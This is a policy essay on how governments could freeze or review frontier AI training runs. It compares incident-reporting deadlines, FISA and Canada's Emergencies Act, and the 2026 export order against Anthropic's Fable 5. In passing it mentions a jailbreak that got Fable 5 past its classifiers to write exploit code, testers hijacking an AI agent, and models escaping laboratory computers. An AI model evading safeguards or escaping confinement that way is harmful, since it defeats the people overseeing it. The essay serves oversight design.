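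Much of the dispute so far has been over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. An emergency clause can avoid part of the dispute because the official can read a confidential report, with a public version to follow later. The clause could require evaluators to tell her directly, within hours and without redactions, when they see signs that the trigger has been met. It could also forbid the company from punishing anyone who helps the evaluators.

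However, voluntary access may not last through a real dispute, because a company facing a long freeze could end the contract. An official with a legal right of entry would not depend on the company's goodwill. According to The Decoder, Amodei himself has called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models.

### How soon companies must report an incident

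When no evaluator is present, the official depends on the company to report. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models set reporting deadlines, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The table adds SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
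|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Developers of the most powerful models who don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay.

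All these deadlines are much shorter than the 84 days the government waited to learn of the Medicare access. But the clock generally starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that looks less carefully gets a later deadline. OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. If a five-day rule had applied from that point, the report would have been due on 25 July, about a month before METR's investigation came out. A drafter could instead start the clock when the company should have known of the incident, or when a victim goes public.

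The bigger gap is that these rules cover only incidents. A laboratory whose model jumps from day-long to month-long jobs may have nothing to report, since nothing has gone wrong. The clause therefore needs a separate duty to report test results, with its own deadline, because a drafter shouldn't count on laboratories coming forward voluntarily, as the one in the invented case did.

### A rough finding first

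The institute in the invented case needs six weeks for a full evaluation, but in the first few days the official only wants to know whether the danger is plausible enough to keep the run frozen. The institute could rerun the laboratory's confinement tests on its own copy of the model, check the scoring software and read a sample of the transcripts. After three days, say, it would report that the danger is confirmed, ruled out or still open. The full finding would later replace this rough one.

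This only works if the institute already has the test software, secure access to the model, staff with the right clearances and a written agreement on which results count. OpenAI has had a voluntary arrangement of roughly this kind with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and so could learn how the system was built before testing the released version.

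The same exercise shows how a rough finding can mislead. CAISI's testers found two new security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and their attack succeeded about half the time. If the clause had treated the first finding as final, the official would have lifted the hold on a system that an attacker could take over. So perhaps a reassuring rough finding should only loosen the hold while the full evaluation runs, for example by letting training continue but keeping the model off the internet.

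In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in 2025 with two stages of warning, called "yellow lines" and "red lines". According to Zhang and colleagues, a model nearing a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A drafter could attach the rough finding to the yellow line and the full finding to the red line.

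### How likely the danger has to be

Even if a finding takes only three days, the official must decide whether to act or wait during that time. Suppose she thinks the emergency is real with probability *p*. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, meaning the harm the hold does if there is no danger. Let *D* be the net harm from waiting during a real emergency, which is the extra harm caused by the delay minus the harm the hold would have done.

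If she acts, she loses *F* only when the danger is not real, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she waits, she loses *D* only when the danger is real, so her expected loss is *pD*. Acting is better when *pD* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If waiting during a real emergency costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

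| Cost of waiting (*D*) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter of *F* | 80% |
| Equal to *F* | 50% |
| 20 times *F* | about 5% |
| 100 times *F* | about 1% |

The first row might correspond to seizing a laboratory, and the last two to a short freeze. An official who follows the 5% rule will freeze many harmless runs, and should tell everyone this in advance.

*D* is easy to overestimate because it should include only the harm that a prompt hold would prevent, which may be much less than the whole catastrophe. Suppose waiting looks 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but a rival has nearly the same model and freezing one laboratory has only a one-in-four chance of helping. *D* then falls to 5 times *F*, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

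If the finding comes in three days instead of six weeks, a mistaken hold and a mistaken wait are both shorter. If the harm from each falls by the same proportion, the threshold stays at 5%, but the official risks much less either way.

But nobody knows *p*. Mengesha and colleagues argue that likelihood estimates fail for AI, and point out that official reviews have acknowledged this problem for this kind of risk. As an example of planning around a forecast, they cite the United Kingdom, which ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk and prepared for it, but then faced COVID-19, which spread through people without symptoms.

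That is a serious problem for a risk register that ranks dozens of threats, but less so for a yes-or-no decision about one model. The official can use the formula to work out how much worse waiting would have to be to justify a hold. It would have to be 9 times worse if the danger is 10% likely, and 99 times worse if it is 1% likely. If her advisers' estimates run from 10% to 30%, and they agree that waiting is at least 20 times worse, she can act without settling on one estimate. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the rule doesn't settle the decision, and she should look for a cheaper measure that she would not regret either way.

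*D* is a bigger problem than *p*, because whoever estimates *D* controls the result. A minister who says that waiting is a thousand times worse than a false alarm needs only a 0.1% chance of danger to justify acting, and almost any advanced model might meet that threshold. If she includes human extinction in the calculation, hardly any test could lower the probability enough to stop her. The laboratory has the opposite temptation, and will say that a ten-day freeze means losing the race to a rival, and perhaps to China, which makes *F* enormous.

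The best protection is for the legislature to set the ratio when it writes the clause, with one threshold for short holds and a much higher one for controlling powers, so that only the probability is left to judge in the emergency. When there is time, the institute should make that judgment, because it doesn't gain the powers. Legislators will get the ratio wrong for some emergencies, but they will at least choose it before anyone knows which company will be frozen.

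The ratio also has to change as a hold gets longer. If a ten-day hold justifies a 5% threshold, extending it to 100 days makes a false alarm about ten times as harmful. If the harm from waiting stays the same, it is then about twice the harm from a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 33%. An official who paused the run on a hunch would therefore need stronger evidence to extend the hold.

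### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard

OpenAI used something close to a low threshold in August 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It formally placed the model at that level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

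An ordinary trigger requires somebody to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's standard reverses the burden of proof, so precautions start unless somebody shows that the model is not dangerous. The reversal gained OpenAI 25 days. In that time, the length of task a model can manage grows by only about 15% if it doubles every four months, but it would grow more than fourfold if it doubled every 12 days.

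Reversing the burden of proof also gives companies more reason to test their models. Under an ordinary trigger, an untested model counts as safe, so a company in a hurry has a reason to avoid thorough testing. If doubt is enough to impose a hold, the company has a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly, and it can do so more easily than anyone else.

But no test brings the probability of danger to zero, so the clause has to define "ruled out". Under the formula, danger is ruled out when the evidence puts its probability below the fixed threshold, such as 5%. Without a definition, the company decides what the words mean. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next stage of its safety protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define that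 stage, including tests for early warning signs, before it trained a model like this one. By 2025 its policy had general thresholds for the stage but not those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise. A public authority should therefore write the tests, or at least approve any change to them.

The opposite danger is that nobody can ever rule anything out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said in the same report that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems get more complex. If that continues, every powerful new model will fail the standard, and an emergency power will become a permanent licensing system without any legislature having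 voted for it.

A time limit on the reversed burden of proof would help. Doubt alone could justify the first ten days, for example, but after that the official would need positive evidence of danger. She could also choose a milder response than a ban. OpenAI itself found Astra to be "Critical", but began releasing it to selected customers, with limits on its cyber functions, two days after the formal designation.

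OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own model, and another company might have dismissed its own doubts more easily. Under a law, the official or the institute would have to decide whether the danger remained unresolved. The time limit also needs an exception for missing evidence, or a company could wait out the ten days. If the company withholds the training records or sends the evaluators home, the ten-day count should pause until they have what they need, so that obstruction prolongs the company's freeze.

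## Letting officials declare first and be reviewed afterwards

An official who freezes a training run because nobody can rule out danger is acting before anyone independent has agreed with her. Two existing laws let officials act first and be reviewed afterwards. A US surveillance law lets one official start a wiretap, but a judge must approve it within a week. Canada's Emergencies Act lets the cabinet declare a national emergency and answer for it later to Parliament, a public inquiry and, if anybody sues, the courts. The US procedure is closer in scale to freezing one training run, while the Canadian one is closer to taking wide powers over an industry.

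### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The US government normally needs a judge's order to tap the communications of a suspected foreign spy inside the country. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, must approve the application. A judge of a special court must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

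GovInfo's *Issuance of order*, the official text of this part of the law, lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance in an emergency before getting a court order. The Attorney General must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order first and that the facts would justify one. When authorizing the surveillance, the Attorney General must inform a judge, personally or through a deputy, and must then file a full application as soon as practicable, within seven days at most.

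Without a judge's order, the surveillance has to stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or seven days after the authorization, whichever comes first. The filing deadline also runs from the authorization, so an Attorney General who files on the last day leaves the judge almost no time to rule and risks having to stop the surveillance.

The law also limits what the government can do with information from surveillance that no judge approved. Officials can't use it as evidence or disclose it in any official proceeding. If it concerns a US citizen or another "United States person", they can't use it in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception when the information points to a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

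A judge can't make officials forget what they heard, and a tip from a rejected wiretap might still steer an investigation. These limits are also weakened by having the Attorney General assess whether the government obeys them. Still, they remove much of what a dishonest official could gain from inventing an emergency. A similar clause for AI could require the government to delete any copy of the model it took if a judge refuses to confirm a hold, and bar it from using the laboratory's files in an unrelated prosecution or contract negotiation. Evidence of a danger to life would be an exception here too.

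Congress raised the time limit from 24 hours to 72 in December 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and to seven days in July 2008. A longer limit gives government lawyers time to prepare a more careful application, but it also leaves one official's decision unreviewed for longer. A ten-day hold in an AI clause would likely face later pressure for an extension, perhaps to thirty days.

Provisional powers can also be used one after another. Since 2015, the head of an intelligence agency has been able to continue surveillance, for up to 72 hours, of a foreigner who has just entered the United States if stopping would threaten someone's life. The Attorney General can then begin a seven-day emergency authorization, allowing up to ten days of surveillance in total without a court order. If an AI clause lets both a duty officer and a minister impose a hold, it should limit the combined length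 of the holds as well as the length of each one.

The main weakness of FISA review is that the judge hears only from the government, because the target isn't supposed to know. To compensate, the law requires the government to keep its applications for at least ten years. If prosecutors want to use the results in court, they must tell the accused, who can ask a judge to exclude that evidence. A 2024 amendment also required the Attorney General to issue procedures to ensure that applications aimed at US persons are accurate and complete. But an AI laboratory would know that its run had been frozen, so a judge could hear its side within days.

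### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's old War Measures Act gave courts very little to review, because it made a government proclamation "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection existed. Parliament replaced that law partly because of criticism of how the government had used it in the October Crisis of 1970, according to the Federal Court of Appeal (2026). The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) requires the cabinet to believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists, so a court can ask what the grounds were and whether they were reasonable.

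The Act sets different rules for different kinds of emergency. A public welfare emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic, lasts up to 90 days. A public order emergency, which must arise from threats to national security, lasts up to 30. Before declaring the latter, the cabinet must normally consult the affected provinces, although it can consult some of them afterwards if waiting would endanger the response. The declaration then follows this timetable:

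| Step in a public order emergency | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The declaration takes effect | The same day |
| The government shows Parliament each emergency order | 2 sitting days after making it |
| The government gives Parliament its reasons and a motion to confirm the declaration | 7 sitting days after the declaration |
| The declaration expires, unless the cabinet extends it | 30 days after the declaration |
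| The cabinet calls an inquiry | 60 days after the emergency ends |
| Parliament receives the inquiry's report | 360 days after the emergency ends |

A sitting day is a day when the chamber meets, so seven sitting days can take much longer than a week. But if Parliament is in recess, it must meet within seven days of the declaration.

Either chamber can end the emergency immediately by voting against the motion. Each must start debating the motion on the next sitting day and continue without interruption, but there is no deadline for the vote. If neither chamber votes, the powers continue until the 30 days run out, whereas under FISA inaction ends the surveillance. The cabinet can extend the powers any number of times, for up to 30 days each time, but each extension needs a new motion.

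Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force a vote on the declaration by filing a motion to revoke it. Their chamber must take up the motion within three sitting days and vote after no more than ten hours of debate. A government with a loyal majority would still win.

The Act also bars the cabinet from using its emergency powers to change the Act, including its safeguards. An AI clause should contain the same prohibition, because otherwise an official could use an emergency order to postpone her own review.

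### What the reviews of 2022 could still change

Canada used the Act for the first time in February 2022. Hundreds of vehicles had converged on Ottawa in the "Freedom Convoy", a protest against COVID-19 rules, and other protesters had blocked several crossings on the US border. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. Its orders banned some assemblies, required tow-truck operators to help remove vehicles, and told banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in the banned activities. The police gave banks information on about 57 people and organizations, and the banks froze about 257 accounts.

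From 17 to 21 February, police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and cleared the blockades. On 21 February the House of Commons voted to confirm the declaration of emergency. The government revoked it two days later, after nine days in force and before the Senate had voted. Reviews of the declaration are still going on.

| Review | Time from the declaration to the result | What it could still change |
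|---|---|---|
| House of Commons vote | 7 days | Whether the powers continued |
| Public inquiry | About 12 months | Public opinion and future policy |
| Federal Court | About 23 months | Whether the declaration was lawful, and the precedent for the next one |
| Federal Court of Appeal | About 47 months | The same, with more authority |

Only the House of Commons could still have stopped the emergency measures, and it voted on the day the police finished their operation in Ottawa. A vote against the government would have unfrozen the bank accounts a little sooner, but it could not have undone the arrests.

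The inquiry, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers. In February 2023 it concluded that the government had met the threshold for declaring an emergency. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court concluded that the declaration was unreasonable and exceeded the government's legal powers. Mosley had to decide whether the government had obeyed the law, whereas the inquiry was examining the political situation and recommending what to do in future.

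Mosley found that the declaration failed two legal tests, as the Federal Court of Appeal explains in its judgment. One required that ordinary law be unable to deal with the situation effectively. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest border crossing, the day before the declaration, after an ordinary court injunction. In Alberta, police had made arrests and seized weapons under the normal criminal law. Ottawa was the only place where the authorities weren't coping, and Mosley was not convinced that even this required the Act.

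The other test required a "threat to the security of Canada". The Act takes its definition from the law on Canada's intelligence service, and the relevant part requires serious violence or the threat of it. Mosley held that the economic harm the blockades caused didn't count as violence. He added that the government's reasons would have been sufficient if Parliament had left the phrase undefined.

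If the trigger in an AI clause is "a serious threat to public safety", a reviewer can do little more than ask whether the official was sincere, but if it is "a model that can escape from the laboratory's computers", the reviewer can check the test results. A narrow definition will make some sensible holds unlawful, because no drafter can foresee every danger. That is a reasonable tradeoff for controlling powers, but for a hold of a few days, a drafter could accept a looser definition and rely on the short time limit.

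In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against the government. According to the court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the orders also violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches and seizures. The court called the way the government carried out the bank measures "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". Mosley had found that the police needed only a "bare belief" about somebody before an account was frozen, and that the people affected had no procedure for contesting the freeze.

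The Canadian courts were less deferential than courts usually are. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency*, a commentary on the appeal ruling, calls "reflexive deference" the norm when common-law courts review declarations of emergency. A drafter in another country can't count on judges there being as willing to overrule a government.

The government could still win the case. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government considers its measures targeted, proportional and limited in time. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, together with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* notes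 that agreeing to hear the appeal does not overturn either ruling. More than four years after the nine-day emergency, its lawfulness is still not settled.

A review this slow can't control an AI emergency. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than fiftyfold in 23 months. By the time a court ruled on a hold, the model it covered would be obsolete, and the laboratory might have lost its market or been taken over by the government. A late ruling can still influence the next official considering declaring an emergency, but only if she expects to be in office, or at least to care about her reputation, when a court rules on her own declaration.

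### How the court got its evidence

Mosley at first leaned towards the government. He wrote of the ministers, "Had I been at their tables at that time, I may have agreed". He credited the civil liberties groups' legal arguments with helping to change his mind, and acknowledged that he had hindsight and a fuller record than the cabinet had. Arguments from the government's opponents therefore contributed to the review, and FISA's emergency procedure has no equivalent in its first week.

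When one of the groups asked for the papers behind the declaration, the government at first listed only six documents: the declaration itself, the two sets of emergency measures and the formal orders approving them. It withheld the rest as cabinet secrets. After the group went to court, the government released edited minutes of the key meetings.

The government also argued that the legal decision-maker was the Governor General acting with her council, not the cabinet, so papers that only the cabinet had seen were irrelevant. The appeal court rejected this because the Governor General acts on the cabinet's advice and no separate meeting had taken place. If the government had won this point, the judges would have had little to examine except the government's published explanation.

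The inquiry produced some of the most useful evidence. The head of the national police had emailed a minister's chief of staff that police had not yet exhausted their existing tools. She testified that she had been unable to present this view to ministers when they met the day before the declaration. Senior intelligence officials confirmed that their service had never assessed the protests as a threat to national security in the legal sense. The inquiry found in the government's favour, but its witnesses and documents helped the government's opponents win in court. A review that reaches the wrong answer can still be valuable if it makes officials testify and puts their answers on record.

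The government also argued that the case was moot because the emergency was over. Mosley heard it anyway because a future government might take similar measures without knowing whether they were lawful. An AI clause should explicitly let courts hear such cases. Otherwise an official could escape review by lifting any doubtful hold the day before the hearing.

### Gross's case for acting outside the law

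FISA and the Emergencies Act both bring emergency action inside the law. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that in extreme cases officials should act outside it. If the law forbids something that an official sincerely believes is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, she should do it anyway, openly admit that she broke the law, and explain why. The public then decides whether to ratify her action, for example through legislation, or let her face the consequences.

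She can't know in advance which it will be. Gross considers this uncertainty useful because an official who could lose her career, and perhaps go to prison, has a strong reason to break the law only when she thinks the danger is extreme. The law itself stays unchanged, and everybody can see that she broke it.

Gross worries that exceptions written into the law will not stay exceptional. In a reply published in Boston Review, Gross describes an "assumption of separation", the belief that a country can keep its counterterrorism measures apart from its ordinary law. People tolerate extraordinary measures more easily when they believe this. FISA's history gives the concern some support, since a 24-hour exception became a seven-day one within seven years. But the government still needs a judge's approval to continue beyond that.

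If no law let the official in the invented case freeze the run, under Gross's model she would order the laboratory to stop, publish her reasons the same day, and ask the legislature to approve what she had done. If it refused, she would have no special defence against a lawsuit or a prosecution.

The most serious objection is that frightened people ratify too easily. Soon after an alarm, most of what the public knows comes from the official who raised it. The emergency measures may burden only a few unpopular parties, and a large AI company might well be one of them. If approval is almost certain, the official risks very little, and uncertainty about the outcome no longer restrains her. Each approval also makes the next unlawful act look more normal. Canada's House of Commons confirmed within a week a declaration that two courts later found unlawful, though party loyalty may explain the vote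 as well as fear does.

If the review waits until people are calmer, the public might punish an official who had saved it. A hold that works looks the same from outside as a false alarm, because in both cases no catastrophe happens. The risk of being punished could deter a conscientious official from acting while doing little to stop an ambitious one who controls the evidence.

Acting outside the law would also be difficult in an AI emergency because officials need other people to cooperate. A laboratory with good lawyers could ignore an order that has no legal basis, and a cloud company that obeyed one by cutting off a customer's computing power could be sued by the customer. FISA protects companies from being sued for helping with an emergency request, so they can comply at once. In an AI emergency, a lawful order would therefore probably work faster than an unlawful one.

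Gross's model is more useful as a last resort for dangers the drafters didn't foresee, but any clause should include his demand for candour. The official should sign the declaration herself and state which normal procedure she is skipping and why it would be too slow.

### What makes a later review effective

The review needs a fixed deadline, which for a hold on a training run should be within days. FISA's seven days would suit the invented case. The official freezes the run on Friday, informs a judge the same day, and files her reasons within 24 hours. The institute delivers its rough finding on Monday, and the judge hears both sides in time to rule by the following Friday. The clause should count calendar days rather than sitting days, because a model's capabilities keep growing while Parliament is in recess.

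The official should give her reasons early so that she can't improve them with hindsight. The Canadian government gave Parliament a written explanation two days after the declaration, and the courts later treated it as the reasons for the decision. A slower inquiry into whether the official behaved honestly can follow within a year, but the hold should not depend on it.

The official also should not choose who reviews her. The Chief Justice of the United States selects the judges of the surveillance court, so an Attorney General can't appoint a friendly one. In Canada the cabinet calls the inquiry into its own declaration. The inquiry agreed with the cabinet and the courts did not. They were answering different questions, so the disagreement proves nothing about bias, but the protesters had an obvious reason to distrust a process the cabinet had set up. An AI clause could name a standing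 panel of judges, with technical advisers who already have security clearance, and assign each case by lot, so that neither the official nor the laboratory could pick a sympathetic judge.

Evidence is harder to secure, because both sides may want to hide some of it. The laboratory should have to preserve the frozen model, its training records and the transcripts of its tests, with a copy that neither the laboratory nor the model can alter. The official should have to preserve her papers, including a record of who contacted her. In the invented case, she has heard from a rival that would benefit from the freeze, and the judge needs to know what the rival told her. Canada's dispute over cabinet papers shows that a general duty to cooperate isn't enough. The clause should list the documents and require both sides to deliver them under seal within, say, 48 hours. The judge could read secret material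 in private, so secrecy would not justify withholding it.

If the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, the power should lapse. Otherwise an official who wants to keep the power benefits from every delay. A lapse is more dangerous for AI than for surveillance, however, because ending a hold too soon may let a dangerous training run restart, while ending a wiretap too soon loses the government some intelligence. The clause can reduce this risk by providing a substitute judge and by letting the judge grant one short extension based on a rough finding. Any further extension should require fresh evidence and a new decision, and a legislature could also require a larger majority each time.

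The official can also act on weaker evidence if the hold reliably lapses. If a ten-day hold could run for 30 days because reviewers said nothing, as can happen in Canada, a mistake would do about three times the harm, and a 5% threshold for acting would rise to about 13%.

Finally, officials who declare an emergency in bad faith should face a penalty. In *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, Eyre, a former provincial minister, complains that nobody who introduced Canada's emergency measures will go to jail or face any other sanction. Eyre sides with one of the groups that sued, but the complaint points to a real gap, since two courts ruled against the government and the people who made the decision personally lost very little.

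Punishing every official whom a court overrules would be a mistake, though. An inquiry and two courts disagreed about the same nine-day emergency in Canada, so even a careful official can easily be overruled. If that could ruin her, she would wait for certainty, and the clause would lose the speed it was meant to provide. The penalty should apply only to an official who knowingly makes a false statement, conceals evidence or uses the hold for some other purpose. The state can compensate people harmed by honest mistakes. Under Canada's Act, people who suffer loss from emergency measures can receive compensation if they give up the right to sue over it.

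Bad faith is difficult to prove, which limits what a penalty can do. Let *G* be what a dishonest official gains from a false declaration, *P* the penalty, and *q* the chance that a review proves what she did. The penalty outweighs the gain only if

*q* × *P* > *G*

If reviews expose one dishonest declaration in ten, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to deter officials. A drafter can raise the chance of exposure, *q*, by letting the judge infer bad faith when an official has destroyed records she had a duty to keep. It may be easier to reduce the gain, *G*, as FISA does by restricting what officials can do with the results of a rejected wiretap. An AI clause could cancel any contract, board seat or model access that the government obtained from the laboratory during the hold, unless a judge had approved it beforehand.

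## Judging two American attempts of 2026: the Fable 5 order and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two AI models worldwide for more than two weeks. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to give the government a shutdown power specifically for AI. The letter was an export restriction that worked like an emergency order. The bill defines its trigger more carefully, but puts almost no outside check on the official who decides whether it is met.

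### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. Fable 5 was for the public, so smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that appeared to seek help with an attack.

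Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon.

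From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any "foreign person" access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and no time to build a narrower restriction, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Anyone drafting an emergency power should work out what a company will do in the time it has, because that may go well beyond what the order requires.

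| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter and Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter | 4 |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government | 11 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | 19 |

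### How a private letter can restrict one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally restricts a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an *"is informed" letter*, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for dealings with particular customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

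Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, the Commerce secretary may impose "interim controls", for example by informing somebody that an export needs a licence, but only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection describes a regular process, led by the President with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, which must include a period for public comment. So on the face of the text, Commerce can act quickly only after the government has identified the technology through a slow public process.

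Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He was contrasting these letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review. His answer covers whether those departments had to approve this letter, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier process had ever identified models like Fable 5 as a technology to control. If it had not, the interim-controls provision is a weak basis for the order.

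The other ground is a regulation about military intelligence. Its text, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd fit, because Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain how the models would help any country's military intelligence.

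### Whether answering a question is an export

It is also unclear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. When somebody in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on a server, and the user receives only the answer. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who sees only answers has not received the technology. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

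The government could reply that access is a slow way of obtaining the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

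Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is somewhat more favorable to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps build a cyberweapon. But this argument supports restricting particular dangerous answers much better than it supports a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

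Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, brought these questions to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argues that the government exceeded the export statute and other statutes. Legion also invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs.

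Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision as arbitrary. Legion had to work around the export statute, which, according to the official text at GovInfo, exempts its functions from that Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. A court can still ask whether Commerce had the power to issue the letter, but a challenger will find it much harder to argue that Commerce used that power on poor evidence. Canadian judges, by contrast, could ask whether the declaration of emergency was reasonable.

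Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have followed, so the government now has a good argument that the case is moot. Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated, as a company might well do when it needs the government's approval for its next release. A clause should give customers some right to challenge an order, because the company the order targets may prefer to settle.

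### Who verified the danger

Kessler told the committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his Bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI has real expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Rasser notes that its leaders serve at the pleasure of Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who signed the letter. It therefore can't independently verify his decision. If CAISI made an assessment before 12 June, it has not become public. Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

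Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had reasons to protect the company, but it also competes with Anthropic in AI. As in the invented case, the warning came from a company with a stake in the outcome.

Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without any jailbreak. In a fuller comparison it ran later, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

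Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an investigator could easily have checked it by giving the same code and instructions to several other models and comparing their output with Amazon's report to see whether Fable 5 had added anything. Anthropic ran a rough version of this test within hours. CAISI could probably have done it over the weekend, especially since, according to CEPA, the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

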